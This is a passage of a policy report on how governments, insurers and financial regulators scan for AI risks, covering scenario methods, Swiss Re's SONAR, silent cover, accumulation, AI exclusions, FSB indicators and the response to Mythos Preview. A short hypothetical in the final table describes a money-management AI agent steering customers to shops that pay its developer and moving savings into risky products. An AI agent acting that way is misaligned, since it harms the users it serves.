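Other teams have varied fewer factors. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), published for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios. According to *Advanced AI Futures* (Wolf, 2025), they rest on two factors, the pace of AI progress and the concentration of control over its development. *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence* (2025), by the think tank CEPS, uses four, including whether AI automates people's work or assists it. Four factors with two outcomes each would give 16 combinations.

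The new British set uses six uncertainties with five possible scores each, which gives 15,625 combinations. No team can examine them all, so adding detail also gives the team's judgement more influence over the result, and two competent teams could choose different futures from the same evidence. The Centre for Future Generations is open about the role of judgement and does not present its approach as a universally replicable method.

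CETaS, the security research centre of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, took a more technical approach. According to Horton (2026), in *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race*, its April 2026 report examined 15 emerging ways to build AI, including new model designs, training methods and hardware. CETaS expects future gains to come from combining several of these, and access to large amounts of computing power to remain important. It also warns that the dominance of current methods may hide the potential of newer ones, because developers have spent so much effort optimising the current ones.

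Scenarios that give capability a single score leave out how a model is produced. If a dangerous model needed a giant data centre, a government could monitor it by watching data centres, but this would fail if a cheap new method produced an equally capable model. CETaS recommends a standing group of specialists from several disciplines to assess AI developments for national security.

### Surveys and games

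For *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024), Policy Horizons Canada asked hundreds of people inside and outside government to judge how likely 35 disruptions were, how severe they would be and how soon they could happen. A world in which people cannot tell what is true ranked first, and "artificial intelligence runs wild" was in the top ten. Because respondents rated likelihood and severity separately, the survey avoids the ambiguity in the Forum's scores.

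Staff from the same unit led two of the discussion groups at a one-day exercise that Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, held with the think tank CIGI in spring 2025. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes the findings as preliminary and a basis for more detailed planning. An exercise this short can bring out disagreements between officials, academics and business people but is unlikely to settle them.

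In a tabletop game, players take the roles of governments or companies and respond to each other's moves. The best-known game about AI is Intelligence Rising, in which rival teams decide how much to spend on more powerful AI and how much on safety. Facilitators who had overseen 43 games reported in 2024 that races between players were destabilising and that cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe.

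Games are good at showing how a sensible move can provoke a bad response. A minister may learn more from accidentally starting an arms race in a game than from reading that one is possible. However, the games are weak evidence of how real governments would behave, because players will race if the rules reward the fastest developer, and they do not have to answer to voters or shareholders afterwards.

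### The dispute over probabilities

The Government Office for Science doesn't estimate how likely its scenarios are. It argues that deep uncertainty, unlike ordinary risk, cannot be resolved by collecting data or calculating probabilities, and that the real future will contain elements of several scenarios. Another, more practical reason is that if planners read that one future has a 50% chance, many will prepare for that one and neglect the rest.

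The objection to leaving scenarios without probabilities is that planners can't set priorities. Suppose a government can afford only one of two £100 million programmes, and each helps in only one scenario. Retraining workers would prevent £300 million of losses in the Transformation Economy scenario, and manual backups for the power grid would prevent £2 billion in the Take-Off scenario. The backups are the better choice unless Transformation Economy is more than about 6.7 times as likely as Take-Off (2,000 / 300). An official who doesn't estimate the likelihoods still has to choose, and the choice implies a view about that ratio.

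However, the official only needs to judge whether the ratio is above or below 6.7, not estimate an exact probability. The backups are worth their cost only if the chance of Take-Off is above 5% (100 / 2,000), so experts who disagree about whether it is 10% or 40% can still agree to pay for them.

Assigning a probability to a whole scenario is also a bad idea because adding detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. If a story requires six independent developments, each with a 50% chance, the probability of all six is only 1.6%. A single detailed narrative such as *AI 2027* carries the same danger. The British scenarios also overlap, so their probabilities would not need to add up to 100%.

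The British report does make some judgements of likelihood. Its key findings include the expectation that the market for frontier AI will remain highly concentrated, which implies that Open Frontier, with its many competitors, is one of the less likely futures. An explicit estimate would be more useful to readers than this hint.

It is probably best to leave the scenarios without probabilities and forecast specific developments within them, such as whether open-weight models will be less than six months behind closed ones in 2029. The OECD tried something similar with the forecasting company Hypermind, alongside its Expert Group's work. It planned to ask experts for the probabilities of possible AI benefits and risks, and to compare their answers with those of people with good forecasting records. The OECD treated this as an experiment to find out whether such estimates help governments.

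### Evidence that scenarios change decisions

Evidence of the scenarios' effect on what departments do is thin. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used the 2023 scenarios to test policies and that they are in regular demand. This shows that officials find the scenarios useful, or at least convenient, but not that any department spent money differently.

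The most detailed example comes from the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted the 2026 framework for its own planning. It assumed that AI would become highly capable and asked how the health system would use and govern it. The team chose the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios, extended them further into the future, and interviewed clinicians, regulators and others to check whether the scenarios were credible. The account comes from the department's own staff. It describes how they adapted the scenarios but does not report any decision that changed as a result.

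By assuming high capability and leaving out the two slow scenarios, the department also lost one of the more useful tests of the health system's security. In Open Frontier, one of the two omitted scenarios, criminals and hostile states often use AI to attack critical infrastructure. A hospital can suffer such an attack without any dramatic advance in AI.

A department could collect better evidence cheaply. Before a scenario workshop, after it and again a year later, officials would write down their plan, its budget and what would make them change it. If several teams were waiting for a workshop, the department could choose at random which went first and compare their plans with those of the teams still waiting. This would show only whether scenarios change plans. To find out whether the new plans were better, somebody would have to keep the records until 2030.

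## How insurers and reinsurers scan for AI risks

An insurer may already have agreed to pay for a harm when it starts studying the scenario, whereas a ministry can study the scenario before deciding what to do. The insurer sells each policy for a fixed premium, which it calculates mostly from past claims. If a new technology causes losses that the policy's wording happens to cover, the insurer has to pay even though the premium did not account for them. Reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, take a share of such losses from many insurers at once.

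Asbestos is the insurance industry's standard example of a costly risk it missed. Insurers sold ordinary liability policies to manufacturers for decades, and workers who had breathed in the fibres fell ill and sued long afterwards. According to Swiss Re's *Emerging Risk Improving the top line* (2019), the reinsurer's chief risk officer asked in 2000, "What will be the next asbestos?" The slides list other costly developments that the industry missed, including tobacco claims and floods in Thailand that cut supply chains. Swiss Re created its scanning system, SONAR, to notice such developments earlier.

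### From an employee's note to a new contract

SONAR stands for Systematic Observation of Notions Associated with Risk. Swiss Re's *SONAR* report describes it as an internal crowdsourcing platform for underwriters (who decide which risks to accept and at what price), client managers, risk experts and other staff. For example, an underwriter who notices that several machinery makers now use the same AI model to write their operating manuals could enter this as a "notion", even if no one has been hurt yet.

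Swiss Re's *Our SONAR framework* explains that specialists periodically group these notes, assess what each group could do to the business, and then investigate selected topics in depth. They sort themes by impact, how soon the harm could appear, and the most exposed line of business. In its newest report, Swiss Re (2025) also scores the impact on each line from 0 to 4. The faulty manuals might get a 3 for casualty insurance, which covers liability for injuries, and a 1 for life and health.

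The company can then limit how much cover it sells to firms that rely on the model, raise the price, or change the wording of the policy. If the manuals raised a manufacturer's yearly chance of a £500,000 claim from 1% to 1.5%, for example, the expected cost would rise from £5,000 to £7,500. According to Swiss Re's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the executive committee sets the major risk limits and the underwriting standards. Separate risk staff check the total exposure across the group.

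The published SONAR reports include the themes but not the decisions that followed, so outsiders cannot tell how often a note led to a new limit or how many notes were false alarms. Swiss Re also warns that the themes do not cover its entire risk landscape. Its chief risk officer, quoted by Insurance Day, calls SONAR "a conversation starter".

### AI's ratings since 2023

Swiss Re has given at least one AI theme its highest rating in each of the last three editions.

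| Edition | AI theme | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Hackers attack AI systems | High |
| 2024 | Existing policies cover AI losses unintentionally | High |
| 2025 | Digital technology, including AI, leads to more liability claims | High, as a structural risk |
| 2025 | Deepfakes and disinformation help fraudsters | High, short-term |

The 2023 edition of Swiss Re's emerging risks report was about manipulated models, leaked data and stolen models, according to Insurance Business' *Swiss Re unveils report on emerging risks*. A year later, Risk & Insurance's *AI, Natural Catastrophes Identified As Most Pressing Emerging Risks* (2024) reported that these were the two themes with the greatest potential impact within three years. By 2025, Swiss Re treated digital technology as a structural risk, meaning one that already affects the insurance market. The rating was already "high", the top of the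 scale.

One reason for the 2025 rating was a 66% rise in reported AI incidents between 2023 and 2024. Some of that increase may come from journalists paying more attention to AI. The edition closed in May 2025, before the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, and Swiss Re still listed it as the newest edition in June 2026.

Deepfakes are a useful check on the timing of Swiss Re's SONAR reports. The first SONAR article with deepfakes in its title appeared in the 2020 edition, before the hazard was common but after an insurer had dealt with a case, the voice-cloning fraud of March 2019.

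The CRO Forum, a group of chief risk officers from large insurers, publishes a similar radar every year. Insurance Insider's *CRO Forum adds biodiversity, mental health and inequality to risk radar* reports that it rates risks as low, medium or high over the next five years and beyond. This timescale is reasonable for biodiversity loss but very coarse for AI. If the radar and SONAR agreed about a risk, that would be weak confirmation, because Insurance Journal (2014) reports that Swiss Re uses the Forum's work as one of its sources.

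Other surveys show concern about AI rising quickly. Allianz's *Identifying the major business risks for 2026* ranks AI 2nd among businesses' concerns, up from 10th a year earlier. Li's *CAS and SOA Publish 2026 Emerging Risks Survey* reports that 350 risk managers surveyed by actuarial societies in January 2026 ranked adverse outcomes from AI first of 17 risks. A few months earlier, the World Economic Forum's respondents had ranked AI 30th over a two-year horizon, so rankings depend heavily on the respondents and the questions.

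Insurance claims related to AI have grown more slowly than concern about its risks. Allianz's *AI Risk*, from July 2026, is subtitled "Rising fast, but losses still lag behind". Because Allianz sells insurance, it has little to gain from playing down the danger, so its view that losses lag is more credible than an insurer's warning of enormous losses would be.

Swiss Re Institute's *Tech-tonic shifts* (2024) rates each industry's AI risk over the short and medium term, using reports of AI incidents, past insurance losses and patent applications. The patent applications are meant to indicate future developments, although they are published after a delay. In 2024, Lloyd's, the London insurance market, forecast that generative AI would make smaller cyber losses more frequent and more severe for one or two years, after which better defences would level off the increase. AISI's tests have shown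 no such levelling off in attackers' capabilities, although they do not measure insured losses.

### Silent cover

Insurers call cover "silent" when a policy neither includes nor excludes a type of loss. Swiss Re's *AI*, an article in the 2024 edition of SONAR, found that policies at the time did not mention, limit or exclude AI risks. A policy that covers injuries will therefore usually apply when an AI system causes one, even if the insurer did not consider AI when setting the premium.

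The precedent is "silent cyber", the risk of cyber losses under policies that don't state whether they cover them. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies that its insurers had not designed for cyberattacks. The insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded acts of war, but a New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023. By then, Lloyd's had told its underwriters to state in every policy whether it covered cyber losses.

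Swiss Re recommends testing policies against AI scenarios before similar events happen. In one invented example, a paint maker's chatbot tells a customer to mix two products, which then catch fire.

| Loss | Insurance that might pay |
|---|---|
| The customer suffers burns | The paint maker's general liability policy |
| The customer's warehouse burns down | The customer's property policy |
| The customer's business stops for two weeks | Business interruption cover in the property policy |
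| The paint maker sues the chatbot's supplier | The supplier's cover for software errors |
| Shareholders sue the paint maker's directors | Directors' and officers' liability policy |

A single insurer may have sold all four policies through different departments. Each underwriter could judge the AI risk in her own policy acceptable while nobody added up the total risk. The exercise is cheap, but it covers only the incidents somebody thinks of, and a court may later interpret the policy wording differently.

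### Accumulation

Accumulation is an insurer's exposure to many claims at once from a single cause. Suppose an insurer has sold 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a £100,000 claim in any year. The table compares three ways the claims could be connected.

| | Independent claims | Four models, 250 policies each | One model for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average claims a year | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a year with no claims | Almost zero | 96% | 99% |
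| Claims in a bad year | About 20 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Cost of a bad year | £2 million | £25 million | £100 million |

If an insurer has 1,000 policyholders and their claims are independent, averaging 10 a year, it would receive more than 20 in a year less than once every 500 years. If every policyholder depends on one model that fails once a century, the average is still 10, but the insurer would receive all 1,000 claims in one year and none in the other 99. At an annual premium of £1,200 per policy, it would collect £24 million over 20 years, less than a quarter of the cost of the year in which the model fails.

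Claims experience is also misleading in the one-model case. The insurer has an 82% chance (0.99^20) of seeing no claims in 20 years, and its managers could easily conclude that the policies were safe and sell more of them.

Partial dependence matters too:

variance of yearly claims = *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of policies, *p* is the chance of a claim on each, and *ρ* is the correlation between claims on any two policies. With no correlation, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 3 claims. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to about 10, because each pair of policies adds a little variance and there are many pairs.

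Swiss Re's annual report likewise identifies correlation and accumulation, rather than isolated events, as the main sources of uncertainty in emerging risks generally. An insurer can limit the number of policies that depend on any one AI model, which would move it from the last column of the table towards the middle one. But it first has to know which models its customers use, and customers may not know this themselves if the model is built into another company's software. Four models that share a data centre could also fail together. Financial authorities have a similar worry about banks that depend on a few AI suppliers.

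A 2026 analysis by the Swiss Re Institute and the London School of Economics looked for connections between the risks that 91 large American companies disclose. Moneycab's *Stärker verknüpfte Risiken* reports that the analysis found 24% more links than in 2019, with AI and supply chains becoming important hubs. Companies' lawyers may have become more thorough, so this is weaker evidence than a record of which companies use which AI models.

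### The exclusions of 2025 and 2026

An insurer that cannot measure its accumulated exposure to a risk can exclude that risk from its policies. In the United States, many insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. ISO introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The main one applies to general liability policies and removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, arising from generative AI. The exclusions are optional (Jones Day, *AEye on Coverage*, 2026).

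Some insurers had already written their own AI exclusions. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from corporate policies. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* says, citing that report, that Berkley's proposal would exclude any claim from the use of AI in any form. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion applies to directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability, according to the trade newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence.

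An insurer that files an exclusion may never add it to a customer's policy. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that by July 2026, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes was seeing more insurers file to use the ISO forms. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' association Big I, calls generative AI a "very big topic" among more than 40,000 forms that insurers filed between January and late April. That total includes forms of every kind, so it doesn't measure how many policies exclude AI.

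The new wording will leave some ambiguity. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* gives ISO's definition, which covers systems that learn from data and can create content or responses. A chatbot clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether software that only marks suspicious areas on an X-ray does. Lawyers could also argue over whether the exclusion applies when an engineer uses a chatbot to draft safety instructions, edits them and misses an error.

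### A warning or a commercial retreat

Insurers earn money by accepting risks, so an exclusion is a more credible warning when it loses them business. An insurer that removes cover without lowering the premium gives up little unless its customers leave. AIG also had a reason to emphasise the danger when it told Illinois regulators that claims related to generative AI would probably increase, because it was asking for permission to exclude them.

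Even when an insurer excludes a risk out of real concern, it may be uncertain about the risk rather than convinced that harm is likely. In the accumulation example, the average number of claims was the same in all three cases, but the insurer might still refuse the one-model portfolio because the bad year would bankrupt it.

Insurers may also refuse to cover AI risks because of who wants to buy the cover. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) examined this in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, written for the Geneva Association, an international body of insurers. They surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in six countries. Carrier Management (2025) reports widespread interest in cover for generative AI and a willingness to pay 10–20% more in total premiums, but the keenest buyers were heavy users or firms that had already had serious incidents.

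Because of adverse selection, an insurer may withdraw even though most companies face little danger. Suppose 80 light users of AI each have expected losses of £500 a year and 20 heavy users each have £5,000. If the insurer charges the average of £1,400 and only the heavy users buy, it loses £3,600 on each of them. The 10–20% figure is probably an optimistic estimate of demand, because the survey asked about intentions rather than purchases and the Geneva Association's aims include promoting the benefits of insurance.

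Companies that sell AI cover have the opposite incentive. S&P Global quotes George Lewin-Smith, head of the start-up Testudo, who expects AI to affect every line of insurance and wants to start underwriting early. He benefits if companies worry about AI, and even more if their ordinary insurers exclude AI risks.

An AI exclusion gives a horizon scanner reason to ask questions, but it is poor evidence of a particular hazard. A narrow exclusion, such as one for errors in AI-written operating manuals, would be more informative than an absolute one. Exclusions are also weaker evidence when twenty insurers adopt the same ISO form than when twenty reach the same conclusion from their own claims.

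Prices would be better evidence of how likely insurers think AI losses are. An insurer that excludes AI losses from a policy might offer £1 million of that cover back for £2,000 a year. If it expects to spend 60% of its premiums on claims, it expects to pay £1,200 a year. That is equivalent to a 0.12% yearly chance of a claim for the full £1 million, and officials could track how this figure changed. The estimate would still come from a company selling the cover, but competitors could undercut its price if it were much too high.

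## How financial authorities and digital regulators watch for AI risks

If an AI failure stopped several banks from making payments on the same day, central banks and financial supervisors would have to deal with it. They therefore look for weaknesses that could hurt many firms at once, which they call threats to financial stability. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), based in Basel and chaired by Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey, coordinates this work among authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions.

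### From a channel to an indicator

The FSB (2024) identified four weaknesses that AI could worsen: dependence on outside suppliers, markets that move together, cyberattacks and poorly understood models. It also discussed fraud and disinformation. Its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) proposed indicators for each. Central banks have since identified another source of risk, the lending and share prices that depend on AI investment.

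| Channel | How trouble could spread | Possible indicator | What the indicator leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | One AI supplier fails and many banks lose the same service | Number of critical AI services per supplier | Services that firms wrongly consider unimportant |
| Similar models | Funds using the same model sell at the same moment | Number of firms using each model | How much each firm lets the model decide |
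| Cyberattack | Attackers use AI to break into a payment system | Number of AI-related attacks | Attacks that are possible but have not happened |
| Fraud and disinformation | A fake video starts a run on a bank | Complaints and deepfake fraud cases | Victims who don't know that AI was involved |
| AI investment | AI companies earn too little, so shares fall and borrowers default | AI companies' debts and banks' exposure to them | Commitments that do not count as debt |

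Disinformation can bring down even a sound bank. Suppose a bank has £100 million in deposits, keeps £15 million in cash and has put the rest into long-term loans. If a fake video of its chief executive frightens customers into withdrawing £16 million, the bank runs out of cash unless somebody lends it more.

The second channel is the hardest to measure because funds that sell together may be using the same model or reacting to the same bad news. The FSB acknowledges that authorities have no direct indicator of interactions between AI models, and that there is little evidence so far of AI-driven correlations affecting markets. It cites a working paper that used ChatGPT outages as a natural experiment and found links with trading volume, price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices. Because traders don't choose when the service fails, these links suggest that some of them rely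 on ChatGPT, but they don't show that ChatGPT makes them trade alike.

### The concentration index

To measure reliance on a few suppliers, an authority can borrow a tool from competition policy, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. It squares each supplier's percentage share and adds the results:

index = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

If three suppliers have market shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. A single supplier would give the maximum of 10,000, and a hundred equal suppliers would give 100. Squaring the shares gives large suppliers extra weight. Dividing the index by 10,000 gives the probability that two customers picked at random from a large market depend on the same supplier. In the three-supplier example, that probability is 38%.

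The result depends heavily on what the shares measure. In this invented example, the three suppliers serve the same banks throughout.

| What the authority counts | Supplier A | Supplier B | Supplier C | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks served | 50% | 30% | 20% | 3,800 |
| Payments that those banks process | 80% | 15% | 5% | 6,650 |
| Banks served, with B and C combined because they use the same cloud company | 50% | 50% (B and C) | | 5,000 |

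The second row is higher because A's customers include the biggest banks. The third row shows a dependence that banks may not know they have. If all three suppliers used the same data centre, the index for data centres would be 10,000, no matter how many AI suppliers the banks could choose from. This concentration is similar to the accumulation that worries insurers.

American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800, but they use that threshold to judge mergers. It is a poor guide to the damage from an outage, which depends on how quickly customers can switch. If provider A failed for five days and its customers could move to provider B in four hours, a high index would matter much less than if moving took a year. The FSB therefore includes switching time and cost among its indicators, although it found little evidence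 that authorities were assessing in depth whether banks could replace their AI services.

The best public data come from surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms treat customers and markets. In 2024, the three most-used suppliers of AI models accounted for 44% of the suppliers firms named, up from 18% in 2022. These figures give a range for the concentration index rather than an exact value. A top-three share of 44% puts the index between about 645, if the three are equal and all other suppliers are tiny, and 1,936, if one supplier holds almost all of that share. A share of 18% puts it at 600 or lower. Concentration among the named suppliers therefore rose, however the shares were divided.

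Part of that rise could still come from a change in who answered, since the 2022 survey had 71 respondents and the 2024 survey had 118. Naming a supplier also doesn't show how much a firm depends on it. Third parties implemented 33% of AI uses in 2024, and firms rated about 16% of those, or roughly 5% of all uses, as highly material. A supplier's failure would therefore probably have done limited damage at the time. But the firms made those ratings themselves, and a single highly material use could be a bank's whole payment system.

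### What the authorities cannot see

In early 2025, the FSB surveyed its members about how they monitor AI. It received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on how widely financial firms used AI, mostly through surveys. Far fewer collected data on its risks, and only a few on whether AI makes markets move together.

Authorities also use different definitions of AI, and firms count their models in different ways. Suppose a bank built two of its ten models, bought three, and bought and modified the other five. It can report that 30% or 80% of its models come from third parties, depending on whether it includes the modified ones. The FSB found both practices. Two countries could therefore publish very different figures for banks that depend on the same suppliers.

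The authorities also collected data infrequently. Fewer than half did so every year, and none did so more often. On METR's trends, the time horizon of the best AI models doubles about two or three times between annual surveys. The US Census Bureau does much better by asking businesses about AI every two weeks, but its coverage is uneven for the largest financial firms, whose failure would matter most.

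Another problem with voluntary surveys is that the firms with the most to hide can decline to answer. One authority attributed its very high response rate to simple questions. Other FSB members recommended cutting surveys to a few valuable questions, which seems right. A quarterly question about each bank's main AI supplier would be more useful for early warning than a forty-page questionnaire every two years.

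For its October 2024 Global Financial Stability Report, staff at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) held confidential discussions with investors, academics and AI vendors, and analysed patent applications for algorithmic trading. The share of these applications with AI content rose from 19% in 2017 to more than half in each year since 2020. This suggests that traders are moving towards AI, although patent data are late and incomplete, as in other fields. Private discussions can reveal what patents do not, but nobody can repeat them in the same form to measure a trend.

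In December 2025, the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, published a study of AI. The study examined how features of AI such as speed, opacity and the use of similar models could worsen familiar weaknesses such as heavy borrowing. This approach is useful because supervisors already have data and rules for those weaknesses. For example, a limit on how much a fund can borrow reduces the damage from a forced sale, whether an AI model or a human manager started it.

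The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which is responsible for the stability of the British financial system, published a paper on AI in April 2025. The committee examined the use of AI in trading and in banks' and insurers' main decisions, as well as dependence on suppliers and cyberattacks, and called for flexible, forward-looking monitoring. It publishes its regular assessments in the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026).

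### The debt behind the AI boom

The FSB's 2025 indicators cover financial firms' use of AI but not how much those firms have lent to AI companies. The FSB left out AI's wider economic effects because their implications for financial stability remained unclear. In the same week, the Bank of England's committee warned that share prices looked stretched, particularly those of technology companies focused on AI. The two bodies were looking at quite different risks from AI, even though the Bank's governor also chaired the FSB.

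When the Financial Stability Board's members met in Basel on 16 and 17 November 2026, they warned that the surge in borrowing for AI investment could lead to defaults if AI companies' revenue or valuations disappointed, according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026). They made AI a priority for 2027.

American data show why this channel needs more than one indicator. *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026) cites Federal Reserve figures showing that debt issued for data centres and other advanced computing had reached $680 billion by October 2026, five times the total for all of 2023. Its share of borrowing by non-financial companies with good credit ratings rose from under 6% to nearly a third over three years.

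AI companies have large financial obligations beyond the debt on their balance sheets. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, expects the seven largest AI companies to have more than $800 billion in balance-sheet debt before the end of 2026. He estimates that their other obligations, such as leases and guarantees, could exceed $3 trillion. On those figures, an indicator that included only balance-sheet debt would capture about a fifth of the total. However, a company may never have to pay out on a guarantee, and adding a guarantee to the loan it covers counts the same money twice.

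Circular financing makes these figures harder to interpret. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI start-up, which spends the money on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales and owns shares in a growing customer, but no money has come from outside the two companies. If the start-up fails to find paying users, the chip maker loses both a customer and an investment. The Federal Reserve also sees a possible benefit, since large companies with strong finances could absorb losses that would otherwise reach lenders. The biggest American bank groups have close to $1 trillion of exposure to large technology firms, data centre developers, related financing vehicles and utilities.

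The European Central Bank (ECB) describes a similar danger in its November 2026 review. It warns that debt-funded AI investment could spread losses from shares to bonds, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). The ECB considers euro-area banks well placed to absorb a shock and is more worried about other financial firms, such as some investment funds, which have weaker safeguards.

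In the Federal Reserve's autumn 2026 survey of market participants, 87% cited AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring. That was 20 of only 23 respondents, so one different answer would change the figure by more than four percentage points. They answered in September and October, so the summer's headlines may explain part of the rise, as with the World Economic Forum's survey. The borrowing figures are much better evidence that the danger itself has grown.

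### The reaction to Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026. According to City AM's *Andrew Bailey steers push for Anthropic to meet global watchdog over Mythos*, the company said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Banks use the same software as everyone else, so an attacker with a similar model could search for ways into many banks at once.

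The authorities reacted within days. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* reports that the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of large banks, while the Bank of Canada met Canadian banks. On 12 April, Reuters (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the Bank of England, the FCA and the UK Treasury were in urgent talks with the National Cyber Security Centre. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026) reports that the Bank of England also planned to discuss Mythos at its Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which brings authorities and financial firms together to prepare for disruption, and at the group's AI taskforce.

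This response was fast partly because of earlier planning. Britain already had rules that require firms to keep important services running. It also had the resilience group and the AI taskforce, so officials did not have to work out whom to invite.

Financial officials had little warning that they would need to discuss Mythos. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) reports that it dominated the IMF and World Bank spring meetings, which most policymakers had expected to focus on the Middle East until just over a week earlier. At an event in New York, Bailey said he woke up to the news that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Business Today (2026).

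Financial authorities had nevertheless identified the right channel of risk. The FSB had named cyber risk in 2024, and British firms ranked cybersecurity first among AI-related risks to the financial system in that year's survey. But the FSB chose the wrong cyber indicators. They counted attacks, internal incidents, incidents at suppliers, and uses of AI for defence. All four could have stayed flat until the day a much more capable model appeared, because none measured what models could do. AISI was already publishing such measurements, and although its early estimates of progress were too slow, a finance official who followed them would at least have expected capabilities to rise rapidly.

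Financial authorities could fix this with little effort by adding AISI's cyber trend to their own indicators and agreeing in advance what result would trigger a meeting with the banks. They would not need to test models themselves. The FSB had suggested in October 2025 that authorities engage with AI companies where appropriate, but the plan for Anthropic to brief the FSB's members came only after the announcement.

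On 22 April, the resilience group said that the British financial industry was "prepared" for the risks from frontier AI (Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026)). This is weak evidence because the group includes the firms whose readiness was in question, and a bank that admitted to being unprepared could frighten its customers and attract attackers. A simulated attack with a published pass rate would have been more convincing, although publishing the weaknesses it found would have created a new danger.

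A joint statement by the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury warned that frontier models' cyber abilities already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, at greater speed and lower cost, and that firms which had neglected basic security would become more exposed. It told firms to find and fix flaws faster, check their suppliers' software, and make sure their boards understood the risk, but said it introduced no new expectations. The authorities evidently thought that the existing rules were adequate and that the problem was firms' compliance with them.

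Repairing software flaws faster also creates risk, which the FSB (2026) raised after its members met on 1 June. Suppose a bank has to install 300 software updates. If each has a 0.1% chance of causing an outage after careful testing, the bank should expect 0.3 outages, but if rushing raises the chance to 1%, it should expect three. Rushing is still better if the delay would probably let an attacker in, so the bank has to decide which flaws are most exposed and repair those first. Many banks also install the same supplier's updates, so one faulty update could disrupt all of them on the same day.

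In a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors on 28 August, Bailey again warned about frontier models (Vasques, 2026). He asked authorities to support the safe release of models and financial firms to make sure they could recover from attacks (FSB, 2026). If open-weight models lag the best closed ones by four to seven months, as AISI estimates, defenders had until sometime between August and November to prepare for widely available models like Mythos.

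The FSB also prepared longer-term guidance on how financial firms should adopt AI. Its draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), appeared on 10 June with 12 practices covering governance across the firm, the management of each AI system and AI-related cyber risks, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). In the final version in October, the FSB warned that some advanced models could make cyberattacks faster and larger. It also dropped earlier advice to treat AI agents as "synthetic employees" and now cautions that agents do not reason like people (PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026)). This is an improvement, because a manager who thinks of an agent as a junior colleague may expect it to notice when an instruction is absurd.

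### Four regulators and one AI agent

An AI agent can cause problems that no single regulator is responsible for. For example, an app that manages a household's money might read the customer's email and bank statements, move savings between accounts and buy things. In Britain, at least four regulators would have questions about it.

| What the agent does | Regulator | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Reads private messages to find bills | Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Does it have a lawful reason to use the data? |
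| Moves savings into a risky product | FCA | Is it giving financial advice without permission? |
| Favours shops that pay its developer | Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Does it mislead customers? |
| Follows a fraudulent advert on a social network | Ofcom | Did the network do enough to prevent the advert? |

The four members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum are the CMA, the ICO and Ofcom, which founded it in 2020, and the FCA, which joined as a full member in 2021. Their horizon scanning combines their own research with discussions with companies, academics and other outsiders. Each year they agree a workplan of subjects that concern more than one of them. This biases the plan against hazards that seem to belong to only one regulator or to none. The Bank of England is not a member, so the forum is not designed to find threats to the banking system.

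In October 2025, the forum asked for outside views on agentic AI, particularly on where companies found the regulators' combined requirements unclear. This is a sensible way to learn about overlapping rules but a less effective way to find harm, because developers are more likely to complain about a confusing rule than to report that their agent has caused someone to lose money. Consumer groups, fraud investigators and banks' complaints departments would be better sources of evidence about harm.

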